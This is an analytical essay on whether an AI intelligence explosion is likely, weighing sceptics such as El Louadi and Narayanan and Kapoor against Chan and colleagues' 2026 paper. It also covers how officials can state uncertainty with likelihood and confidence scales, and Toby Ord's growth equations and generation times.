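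The part of this case about self-sustaining improvement has held up best. In August 2026, people still chose research goals, checked results and oversaw computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Anthropic has acknowledged that nobody has achieved full recursive self-improvement, though Der Spiegel (2026) quotes its warning that systems capable of it "could arrive before most institutions are prepared". *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that agents now run research projects from first idea to finished paper, but that it remains unclear whether improvement loops make frontier research more efficient.

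One experiment shows how far AI agents still were from doing open-ended research in the summer of 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for computing. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

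This is better evidence than El Louadi had, because it tests the judgement that earlier benchmarks left out. But the experiment covered two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped to run it, also have a well-known position to defend. The main test used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but companies have since released stronger models. AI also does not have to do research alone to speed it up, since Anthropic's pace doubled while people were still in charge.

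Other parts of El Louadi's case are out of date. He called existing models "narrow", but a year later models were settling famous problems in mathematics. He saw no sign of acceleration, but METR has since measured acceleration at Anthropic. Models have also begun to help build other models. Kirgis and colleagues mention OpenAI's July announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks.

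Two of El Louadi's graphs were weak evidence even in 2025. One shows a smooth fall in error from 2012 onwards, but he calculated the line from the growth of compute and a standard formula that links compute to error, so it can't bend unless the growth of compute does. The other shows spending on research rising from $52 billion to $250 billion while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. The leading models were already near the maximum score of 100%, so the gains had to shrink.

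The more general reply is that the absence of an explosion is weak evidence against one if no machine has yet reached the point where it would start. Good's claim was about a machine that outperforms everyone at everything, and nobody had built one, so both his supporters and his critics would have expected sixty years without an explosion. Water that has warmed from 20 to 90 degrees without boiling may still boil at 100. The sixty years are evidence against people who set dates, as Good did.

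El Louadi argues that because performance improves smoothly with compute, there can be no threshold. But that relation holds for a given method, and it doesn't show how fast researchers, human or artificial, will find better ones.

But believers can't use the threshold reply indefinitely. If they can always place the threshold a little ahead of today's systems, no amount of waiting could count against their view. The reply was strong when AI did almost none of the work of AI research. Now that AI does a good deal of it, several more years without further acceleration would be real evidence for the sceptics.

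### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument would hold even if AI's abilities suddenly leapt ahead. They distinguish between inventing a new method, such as the language model, building products with it, and diffusion, the slow spread of those products through the economy. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They later regretted the word, and wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

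Electricity had still not brought gains in productivity nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factories benefited only after their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and reorganised the work. AI also spreads more slowly than the number of its users suggests. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess within hours, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades of similar feedback because they had to learn on real roads.

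Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however fast the methods improve. They accept that recursive self-improvement might speed up progress in methods without limit, but they think automation is more likely to increase gradually.

The argument works well for hospitals and law firms but much less well for an AI company, which can immediately use a new model in its own research. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a later essay by the same authors, makes a similar concession about crime. It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their economics but thinks that AI's dangers justify extraordinary measures. They say they had always made two separate arguments. Slow diffusion explains why jobs will not vanish overnight, but it doesn't protect against an attacker, who can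 use AI without first reorganising a workplace. Safety from misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policy based on superintelligence does harm if superintelligence never comes. A government that fears a runaway machine will want powerful AI in very few hands. They think this would concentrate power, weaken competition and leave many services dependent on the same few models, with the same flaws. They also expect the restrictions to grow. Nuclear controls can target enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and rivals can match the leaders within months. To keep capabilities scarce, a government would have to restrict openly available models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers. They recall that the United States once tried to control encryption software because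 criminals might use it, but later gave up most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

This is a strong argument against drastic measures, but it partly assumes that there will be no intelligence explosion. If restrictions delay AI by only a few months, the delay isn't worth the drawbacks at today's pace. In an intelligence explosion, those months might contain several years of progress, and the delay would be far more valuable. The authors partly accept this. They admit that some of what they recommend, such as making AI widely available, could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change course. They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, and many of the resilience measures they list, including early warning systems, would help whether or not an explosion happens.

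Narayanan and Kapoor also use the word "speculative" more carefully than most critics. They call a risk speculative if we don't know whether the true risk is zero and further research could tell us. Early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more observations settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the term to the danger that AI might act catastrophically against its makers' intentions, but an intelligence explosion fits the definition equally well. The astronomers kept measuring the asteroid rather than setting it aside, and Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to make reducing uncertainty one of their main aims.

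### Nearer dangers

The remaining objection is that the subject distracts officials from more pressing work. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who writes about technology policy, makes it in *AI will not "launch" again* (2026). She predicted in September 2026 that AI would not "launch" within six months, and pointed instead to the American elections in November, wars, extreme inequality and damage to the environment. She argued that these are problems of governance and that "AI" is a bad name for them. She was also angry at what she sees as the technology industry's influence over Britain's AI Security Institute.

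Bryson doesn't define a launch, so it is hard to say whether a doubled pace at one company counts against her forecast. The forecast also runs only until March 2027, and officials may need to think further ahead. She suggests that superintelligence has, in a sense, been under way for the 10,000 years since people began to write, which would make it nothing new. But her example also supports the idea of feedback, because writing helped people produce the knowledge that made them more powerful.

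In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023), Matt O'Shaughnessy, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave the charge a more practical form. He wanted leaders to ask whether worries about superintelligence were diverting resources, justifying costly policies or shutting people out of the debate. A good example of the diversion was the set of voluntary commitments AI companies had just made to the White House, which applied only to future models more powerful than any then in existence and so largely left out the products the companies were already selling. He also worried that security forums such as the G7 would take over the subject and exclude civil rights groups.

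El Louadi goes further and calls the fear of superintelligence an ideological distraction that helps dominant firms present themselves as the only ones who can keep us safe. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, makes a similar accusation against technology "prophets". The accusation may well be true of some companies. But a company can profit from a prediction that later comes true, so its motives are a reason to check the evidence more carefully rather than ignore it.

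The criticism that an intelligence explosion is a distraction also depends on the criticism that the idea is unsupported. Few people would call a team of officials working on it a distraction if an explosion had a one in five chance of happening within a few years, as Ege Erdil thinks, but almost any other use of their time would be better if the chance were one in a million. Critics who call the work a distraction therefore also need to say how likely they think an explosion is.

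Some of the work also overlaps. El Louadi lists the concentration of computing power among the harms we can already observe, and an intelligence explosion inside one company would make it far worse. Dealing with it now is useful whether or not that happens. The charge is strongest where staff are scarce. If a small regulator assigns its only AI specialist to scenarios for 2027, nobody is left to check the hiring software that employers are using today.

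## The case for saying it is possible but unknown

Believers and sceptics both take a position on how likely an intelligence explosion is, even when they give no number. A third group says that the likelihood is still unknown and that governments should start preparing anyway. How much a government can learn from this position depends on what "unknown" means, and officials can honestly use the word to mean very different things.

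### The argument of Chan and colleagues

Chan and colleagues published the fullest statement of this view on 28 September 2026, through a University of Cambridge programme on AI science and policy. Besides Hinton and Bengio, the authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; the philosopher Hilary Greaves; and Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia and Anthropic. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

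Their argument goes like this:

1. AI systems already do a large part of AI research and development, and their share is growing quickly.
2. If AI systems took over most or all of the work, a company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. These would build better AI, which would enlarge the workforce again.
3. Four things push against this loop. Ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute and data, some tasks may resist automation, and some steps take months however many researchers a company has.
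4. The evidence on whether the loop would overcome these obstacles is preliminary, mixed and partly indirect, but it suggests that the loop could.
5. The stakes are very high, and once an explosion began there might be little time left to act.
6. Governments should therefore prepare now, without assuming that it will happen.

The conclusion of step 4 is that there is "a coherent pathway" to an explosion and that it is consistent with the existing evidence. This is weaker than saying an explosion is likely, because a pathway with no known obstacle may still have one that nobody has found.

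Steps 4 and 5 lead to step 6 only if the chance of an explosion isn't negligible. An invasion from another planet is possible and would be extremely serious, but no finance ministry budgets for it. Chan and colleagues say that the possibility of severe impacts is "significant enough to warrant urgent attention", but they never put a probability on an explosion. They do offer a mechanism that people can study and trends they can measure, and nobody has either for the invasion. This is a good reason to take the subject seriously, but it doesn't establish how seriously officials should take it.

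RAND, an American research institute, has reached a similar position. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, RAND wants the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. Clark put his name to the cautiously worded September paper less than three weeks before he told the IMF that the singularity had arrived. The lecture was about science as a whole, so the two statements don't contradict each other, but an official who came across both that autumn could easily have thought they did.

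### Which sentences assert and which only allow

Chan and colleagues make claims of quite different strength, and different evidence would count against each. Someone who reads the paper quickly may miss these differences and think every claim is about what could happen.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them | Fact about the present | Company records that show otherwise |
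| AI is on track to do most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it | Forecast without a probability | People still doing most of the work in, say, 2031 |
| If AI did all the work, returns to research stayed at their estimated level and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half | Conditional | A mistake in the model or the calculation |
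| Automation might soon trigger an intelligence explosion | Possibility | Hardly anything |
| Governments should prepare urgently | Recommendation | A negligible chance, or preparations that do more harm than good |

The paper's main claim is only that an intelligence explosion is possible, but it also forecasts, with much less caution, that AI will take over most of the research. The second claim is easy to miss. A reader who expects automation to stall at, say, half the work disagrees with that forecast.

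A reader can also accept the conditional claim without expecting a tenfold speed-up, for example because returns to research may be lower than estimated or compute may run short.

Chan and colleagues also hedged their claims differently in the full paper and in the one-page summary they published the same day through GovAI, a research organisation. The paper describes the evidence as preliminary and "mixed", but the summary drops "mixed". The summary is more cautious about automation, however, because it attributes the idea that AI might soon do all the research to "some experts". These differences are small, but many officials will read only the summary.

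### What an official can mean by "unknown"

Suppose villagers ask their mayor whether the water in the well is safe, and the mayor answers that this is unknown. The mayor could mean any of the following:

- Nobody has tested the water.
- A laboratory tested it and found nothing.
- Two laboratories tested it and disagree.
- The chance that the water is bad lies somewhere between 1% and 40%.
- Nobody can rule out that the water is bad.

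The villagers should ask for a test if nobody has tested the water, and ask how good the test was if a laboratory has found nothing. Suppose one in ten wells in the district is bad, and the test catches nine out of ten bad wells and never flags a good one. A clean result then cuts the chance of bad water from 10% to about 1%. If the test catches only one bad well in ten, a clean result cuts the chance only to about 9%.

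A ministry that looks for signs of an intelligence explosion from outside the AI companies could miss them. Companies use new systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that these companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing. So a ministry that reports "no evidence" should also report where it looked.

When experts disagree, an official needs to follow up differently, by asking what assumption separates them. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes experts who were still divided two months after the paper came out. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas had fitted a model to the data and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely, while Patel expected automated research to take off. Averaging forecasts hides this kind of disagreement.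 If five experts say 5% and five say 95%, the average is 50%, the same as if all ten said 50%. In the divided group, at least five people must be badly mistaken, and asking what they assume differently may help the official find out which ones.

A range is more informative than it looks because it excludes some probabilities. Someone who says "between 1% and 40%" is denying that the chance is one in ten thousand or 90%. "We can't rule it out" excludes only impossibility. It is true of almost any event that breaks no law of nature, and it usually stays true whatever the tests find.

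Several of these meanings can apply at once. By late 2026, many people had examined the possibility of an intelligence explosion and found some evidence, but they disagreed about it. If a ministry says "unknown" because none of its staff has read any of this work, the word describes only what its staff know.

### Three officials with the same answer

Imagine that a minister asks three officials whether an intelligence explosion will happen before 2031.

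The first official puts the chance at 0.1%. She or he starts from the principle, which Williams also accepts, that crazy things rarely happen, and has seen nothing that comes close to outweighing it. The second has read both sides and can't narrow the chance further than 1% to 40%. The third finds the arguments evenly balanced and says 50%.

None of them knows whether it will happen, so all three can truthfully answer "unknown". The minister may well conclude that they agree, even though the third official considers the event 500 times as likely as the first does.

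The difference affects spending decisions. Suppose a warning system costs $10 million, would prevent $1 billion of damage in an intelligence explosion, and is useless otherwise. It pays for itself if the chance of an explosion is at least 1%, because 1% of $1 billion is $10 million. The first official would turn it down and the third would buy it. The second would also buy it, because it breaks even at 1%, the bottom of that official's range.

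Now suppose the system costs $100 million, so the chance has to be at least 10% to justify it. The first and third officials give the same answers as before, but the second can no longer give one, and so has much more reason than the others to pay for research that would narrow the range. Real damage is much harder to price, and no amount of money could compensate for some of it. Even so, the minister can't choose sensibly without knowing which of the three views the word expresses.

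### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew a distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) that explains why officials find it hard to be more specific. Knight said people face a risk when they can work out the probabilities, either by reasoning, as with dice, or from records of many similar cases. A champagne maker, for example, doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share of them will. People face uncertainty when the situation is so unusual that they have no group of similar cases to count, as when somebody starts a company to sell a new kind of product.

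An intelligence explosion is clearly a case of uncertainty. There is no record of earlier ones, and in the nearest comparisons, such as the history of computer chips, people did the research. Policy analysts also use the term "deep uncertainty" when decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the probabilities.

Knight's account of uncertainty still leaves room for officials to give a probability. He observed that business people facing uncertainty make an estimate anyway, and then judge how far to trust it. Officials can hardly avoid doing the same. Given the figures above, an official who turns down the $10 million warning system is acting as if the chance were below 1%, even if they refuse to name a number. Leaving the number unstated makes the judgement harder for anyone else to correct.

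Officials should learn from Knight not to present a probability based on judgement as if it had been calculated from records of a thousand house fires. That requires two statements, one about how likely the event is and one about how solid the basis for that estimate is.

### How climate scientists and intelligence analysts do it

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, separates two scales. **Likelihood** is a probability, and each term on its scale has a numerical meaning. **Confidence** runs from "very low" to "very high", and depends on how good the evidence is and how far the experts agree. We can say with very high confidence that a tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but we would have hardly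 any confidence in giving 50% to each player in a tennis match between two strangers.

American intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. *Analytic Standards* has its own scale of seven likelihood terms, and forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two.

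The three imaginary officials would have to write different things under either system:

| Estimate | IPCC term | US intelligence term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Exceptionally unlikely (0–1%) | None, because the scale starts at 1% |
| 1% to 40% | None fits, because "unlikely" stops at 33% | From "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "unlikely" (20–45%) |
| 50% | About as likely as not (33–66%) | Roughly even chance (45–55%) |

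Mastrandrea and colleagues also say that authors should not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. People who write about AI do something very similar. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) gives a chance of about 50% that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone, which is a different event from an intelligence explosion. Readers will take the figure seriously because Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Irving has reasons for thinking the odds are close to even, but adds that the figure isn't meant to be precise and that it highlights how many basic debates are unresolved. A reader who sees only "50%" can't tell whether it means that the considerations balance or that nobody knows.

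The panel also advises authors to consider judging a cause and its effect separately when one finding depends on another. This suits Good's argument and its modern version, which both have that form. Suppose one official thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will do nearly all AI research by 2030, and a 30% chance that an explosion follows if it does. That puts the chance of an explosion at 18%, leaving out any that start some other way. A colleague who says 20% and 90% also gets 18%. But the first official would learn most from studying the obstacles to an explosion, and the colleague from watching how fast companies automate AI research.

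The IPCC even has a procedure for near-total ignorance. If researchers poorly understand the processes behind an outcome, a report shouldn't assign it a confidence level. The report should describe the evidence and the agreement, then explain which factors govern the outcome and which indicators to watch. An intelligence explosion arguably fits this description today, and a panel that followed the rule might report "limited evidence, low agreement", which is much more informative than "unknown".

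Neither system works as well in practice as in theory. In a 2019 study, which the US government released in 2024, the National Intelligence University found that agencies disagreed about what confidence levels meant, that senior readers found them confusing, and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The study also showed that likelihood and confidence aren't fully independent. For example, it makes no sense for an analyst to say that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow but have low confidence in that judgment, because weak grounds don't justify near certainty.

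The climate panel has had similar trouble. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three of its later reports, notes that critics had complained that authors applied the rules inconsistently and that the differences between the scales were still unclear. Research mentioned in Future Earth's *Medium confusion* suggests that readers who see only the words assign them a wide range of numbers. The obvious remedy is to print the numbers next to the words and give the reasons in ordinary sentences.

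### What a useful admission of ignorance contains

The minister deciding whether to buy the warning system needs to know whether the chance is above or below the break-even point. A statement that the chance is unknown should therefore still give a range of probabilities for a specific event by a specific date.

The minister can't tell from the range alone whether "between 1% and 40%" came from a year's study or a quick guess. The minister also needs the reasons for it, including what the experts disagree about and what information is missing. The evidence on AI changes within months, and unless the officials say what would change their minds, nobody can tell when the statement is out of date, and the officials can keep it whatever happens. ODNI already asks its analysts for much of this. They must explain the causes of their uncertainty and, where appropriate, identify indicators that would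 alter the judgement. They are also told not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

An agency that shared the second official's view might write something like this:

> We put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2031 at between 1% and 40%. We define an explosion as five years of progress, at the 2025 pace, within one year. The range is wide because experts disagree about whether automated researchers would run short of compute for experiments, and because AI companies hold most of the data that could settle the question. We would raise the bottom of the range if progress kept speeding up for another year while compute grew no faster than before. We would lower the top if progress slowed even as AI took over more of the research.

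By this standard, Chan and colleagues explain their reasons well. They go through the obstacles one at a time and admit where they have no direct evidence. They also list data that would help, such as how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI researchers. But they give no range for the explosion itself, and they concede in a note that defining one precisely is "tricky". As a result, the second and third officials could endorse the paper, and so could the first if the stakes seemed high enough.

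The 22 people had such different backgrounds that they may never have been able to agree on a range, but they could have published separate estimates instead. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own estimates before they start talking. Seeing all 22 estimates would have greatly helped governments judge how much weight to give the group's agreement on the word "possible".

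### Can "it could happen" ever be wrong?

A critic can object that this position is too safe. If no intelligence explosion has happened by 2050, it will still be true that one could have. People who only talk about possibilities therefore get credit if the event happens without risking blame if it doesn't.

The objection is correct about the bare claim that an intelligence explosion is possible. But Chan and colleagues go further, forecasting that AI will take over most AI research within a few years. They also cite a tentative extrapolation that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that take months. Anyone will be able to check these predictions soon. Chan and colleagues also commit to a mechanism that evidence could count against. For example, they accept that the limited data available would rule out an explosion driven by software alone if the compute needed for experiments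 grows in step with the largest training runs. Company records could show that it does, and much of their case would then fail.

Advice to prepare can also be wrong, and we should judge it by what the preparations cost and how likely the event was on the evidence at the time, not by whether the event happened. A family that insures its house and never has a fire hasn't made a mistake, but it would have made one if it had paid half the value of the house every year. This is another reason to insist on a range, because without one nobody can show that the preparations cost too much.

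This answers only part of the objection. Chan and colleagues don't say at what point they would withdraw the warning, or whether they would tell governments to stand down if AI did nearly all the research at the leading companies for two years and progress didn't speed up. An official who adopts their position should have an answer ready.

### Does official attention lend credit to a speculation?

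Another objection is that when a government mentions a possibility, people tend to assume that somebody has checked it and found it at least fairly likely, and they may miss the hedges. On the day the paper came out, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) told Axios readers that, according to the authors, AI models that can automate their own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion, whereas the paper says that they could. The article later reports that the authors consider this far from certain, but readers who stopped before that point were left with a forecast.

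Famous names make this worse, because readers may count 22 authors as 22 independent opinions, although the authors rely partly on one another's work. Clark co-wrote the Anthropic report that is the source of the paper's 80% figure for code, and Korinek and co-author Tom Davidson co-wrote the main study it cites on tasks that are hard to automate. This is normal in research, but it means an official can learn little about the strength of the evidence from the number of authors.

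Official language has made a false claim more credible before, with terrible results. The National Intelligence University cites the October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which gave confidence levels for its judgements without explaining them. The analysis was wrong, and the Iraq War followed.

Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, takes this worry more seriously than most people who fear AI. Cotra calls the arguments about superintelligence and the singularity speculative, and thinks society is right to treat speculation differently from established science. If governments relaxed that rule, Cotra expects that we would be more likely to get vaccine bans than thoughtful AI regulation. But speculative arguments shouldn't be dismissed. In 1896, the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm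 the planet, roughly eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. The example is a little too convenient, since we remember Arrhenius for being right and have forgotten most of the speculations from 1896 that came to nothing, but it does show that a speculation can be worth investigating long before anyone can establish it.

Newspapers already report on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, and company leaders give speeches about it. If governments say nothing, the public hears about it mainly from people who sell AI and people who want to stop it. An official statement that opens with a range and says that the evidence is limited would probably make readers less credulous than they are now. It wouldn't protect them completely, since a reporter wrote "will" even though Chan and colleagues had hedged carefully.

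Officials can also study a possibility without making speeches about it. A small team that quietly reads the research and asks companies for data gives the idea much less credibility than a minister who announces a task force. But outsiders can't correct work they never see, so the team would eventually have to publish its reasoning, including its range of estimates.

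## Whether the claim is precise enough to test

An official who puts a probability on an intelligence explosion should be able to say afterwards whether one happened. That would be hard now, because people use the term for different kinds of growth. Chan and colleagues mean years of progress made in months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mean AI capabilities that "go to infinity in finite time". A survey, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses a definition that ends in "exponential growth in AI capabilities", which some measures of AI have shown for years. Two experts who agreed on every fact could therefore still disagree about whether an explosion is impossible or already under way.

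In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the Oxford researcher lists fourteen common mistakes, including using the same words to forecast very different things. In his paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions, he writes the feedback loop as an equation, which helps to distinguish them.

### The growth equation

The simplest version is:

dA/dt = kA^m

*A* is the capability of AI, and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows. The constant *k* sets the starting pace. The feedback exponent, *m*, describes how strongly capability affects its own growth. If capability doubles, the speed stays the same when *m* is 0, doubles when *m* is 1, and quadruples when *m* is 2. (Ord writes *r* for this exponent, but most of the debate uses *r* for the returns to research effort, a different quantity.)

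Growth is slower than exponential when *m* is below 1, exponential when *m* is exactly 1, and hyperbolic when *m* is above 1. Under hyperbolic growth, which is the kind Thorstad doubts, *A* reaches infinity on a definite date.

Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.5 a year, so that growth starts at a rate of 50% a year whatever *m* is. For *m* above 1, the solution is:

A(t) = 1 ÷ (1 − k(m − 1)t)^(1/(m − 1))

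The expression in the first bracket shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = 1/(k(m − 1)), when *A* becomes infinite. This takes 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10 years if *m* is 1.2, and 4 years if *m* is 1.5.

| *m* | *A* after 1 year | After 3 years | After 3.9 years | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 3.06 | 3.90 | Never |
| 1 | 1.65 | 4.48 | 7.03 | Never |
| 1.2 | 1.69 | 5.95 | 11.8 | After 10 years |
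| 1.5 | 1.78 | 16 | 1,600 | After 4 years |

After one year the four cases look much the same. A capability of 1.65 at that point leads to ordinary exponential growth and 1.69 leads to infinity in nine more years, but nobody can measure AI capability well enough to tell the two apart. By the time the cases are easy to distinguish, the fastest is only a year from infinity.

Small errors in *m* also move the date a long way. If researchers estimate *m* at 1.2, give or take 0.1, the singularity could be anywhere from under 7 years to 20 years away. If they are wrong by 0.2, the singularity may never come. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) solved the same equation with *k* set to 1 in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. In his solution, the date is 1 unit of time away for an exponent of 2 and 10 units away for 1.1, and it keeps moving further away, without limit, as the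 exponent approaches 1.

Ord warns that these models' behaviour is "exquisitely sensitive" near such borderlines, while our measurements of AI are rough and noisy. Anyone who calculates a date from this equation should therefore publish the range of *m* they used, because a single year gives a very misleading idea of how much they know.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation above, all growth faster than exponential ends in infinity. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of formula and isn't true of fast growth in general. His counterexample is:

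dA/dt = A log A

Suppose *A* starts at 2 and doubles in the first year. It then squares every year, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. That is one doubling in the first year, two in the second, four in the third and eight in the fourth. This is much faster than exponential growth, which would bring one doubling every year, but *A* remains finite in every future year. If *m* were 2 and the first doubling also took a year, *A* would be infinite after two years.

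The formula could describe a real research community. Suppose *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each works slightly better in a larger community because they learn from one another's results. If that benefit grows with the logarithm of the community's size, total progress is proportional to A log A. Kurzweil had already preferred this form to one that reaches infinity, because he couldn't see how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world.

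Ord accepts that the formula covers a narrow set of cases, and that a small increase in the difficulty of finding ideas would put us outside it. That correction would be minor on its own, but the equation also leaves out the time each turn of the loop takes, and including it changes the result much more.

### Generation time

A differential equation models AI as improving at every instant, like a savings account that pays interest continuously. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help with the next one, and the time this takes is called the generation time.

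If each generation takes 12 months, five years contain five generations. Each may be a hundred or a million times better than the one before, but five finite improvements still produce a finite result. A fixed generation time therefore rules out a vertical asymptote, the point where the curve would go straight up. So does a generation time that varies but never falls below some minimum, even one second.

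For *A* to reach infinity in a finite time, the generation times must shrink quickly towards zero. Suppose they halve each time, from 12 months to 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, like the doublings in Chalmers's example. The running total is 12, 18, 21 and 22.5 months and never passes 24, so infinitely many generations fit into two years. Even if each generation adds only the same small amount to *A*, *A* passes every limit before the 24 months are up.

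Now suppose the generation times are 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, or 12 divided by the number of the generation. These times also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite. Five years contain about 83 generations and ten years about 12,000, but no finite period contains infinitely many. Ord concludes that reaching infinity depends almost entirely on shortening the loop and hardly at all on how much each turn achieves. This is surprising because most people picture an intelligence explosion as a series of ever larger leaps.

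He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops take seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites the program around its model. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so they would probably stall if nothing else improved.

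But an explosion could still be very fast without reaching infinity. Suppose each generation is 10% better than the last, and the generation time falls from 12 months to one month and stays there. Capability grows by 10% a year at first and more than triples each year by the end. Growth is faster than exponential while the generation time is falling, then exponential again at a far higher rate, until capability nears some ceiling and levels off. Ord finds a sequence like this quite plausible. People living through the middle of it would reasonably call it an intelligence explosion, although the curve never comes near a vertical asymptote.

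He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. The usual graphs of AI progress leave these times out. If one company doubles its systems' capability every year in a single long step and another does it in fifty short ones, they look identical on such a graph, but only the first has much room left to shorten its generation time.

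### What nobody expects to become infinite

These equations have to fail at some point, as the exponential equation does for bacteria that run short of food. Ord lists several limits that could make them fail. A silicon chip can do only so much with a given amount of energy, a neural network may be far from the best possible design, and training data lacks much of what people know. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments. Chan and colleagues add that some problems have to be solved in sequence, and that researchers have checked equations of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year.

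Chan and colleagues combine estimates from three fields of AI research, which puts *m* at about 1.39 once AI does all the work. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the ninth is complete after about 17 months, and progress is by then more than ten times as fast as at the start. But the same calculation also fits infinitely many doublings into about 19 months, a result that Chan and colleagues rightly reject. Anyone who uses the 17-month figure has to assume that the equation still works two months before it must break down.

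Some quantities could become infinite without anything dramatic happening. One example is the average number of tasks a system completes between failures. This number is about 100 for a system that fails at one task in a hundred, about 1,000 for one that fails at one in a thousand, and infinite for one that never fails, although the success rate rises only from 99% to 100%. Ord thinks METR's measure, the length of the tasks AI can complete, is somewhat like this. An infinite score would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still learn more slowly than a person or have fewer original ideas.

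### Efficiency and intelligence

In much of the recent economic work, *A* stands for efficiency rather than intelligence. Efficiency here means how little compute an AI system needs to do a given job. Economists prefer it because they can measure it, whereas nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence. It also fits into the loop, because if an artificial researcher needs half as much compute as before, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. Ord says these models describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of artificial researchers rises sharply but none becomes more intelligent.

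The difference between systems that are cheaper to run and systems that can do new things could matter a great deal. Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would produce any human insight. Chan and colleagues similarly note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. They also admit that it is "frustratingly" unclear how a single measure should combine the two kinds of progress.

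A model of efficiency may therefore understate what could happen, because AI systems could work on their own intelligence as well as their efficiency. It could also overstate what could happen, because current methods work best where a computer can check the answer, and even unlimited compute might not produce good judgement on other tasks. A forecast about efficiency could come true while AI remained poor at running a ministry or a laboratory.

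The choice of scale causes the same problem here as it does with Elo ratings in chess, so a claim that AI progress is accelerating means little until we know which quantity is accelerating. By contrast, the date at which *A* becomes infinite is the same whether we plot *A* or its logarithm, because both become infinite at the same moment. That date is the most robust feature of the theory, but nobody expects *A* to actually become infinite.

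### What a testable claim needs

A claim about an intelligence explosion that events could contradict needs four things:

- **A measured quantity**, such as the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard. "AI progress" is too vague.
- **A size of acceleration**, such as five or ten times the pace of a named year.
- **A period**, both for how long the acceleration must last and for when it must happen.
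- **A result that would count against it**, agreed in advance, so that nobody can move the threshold later.

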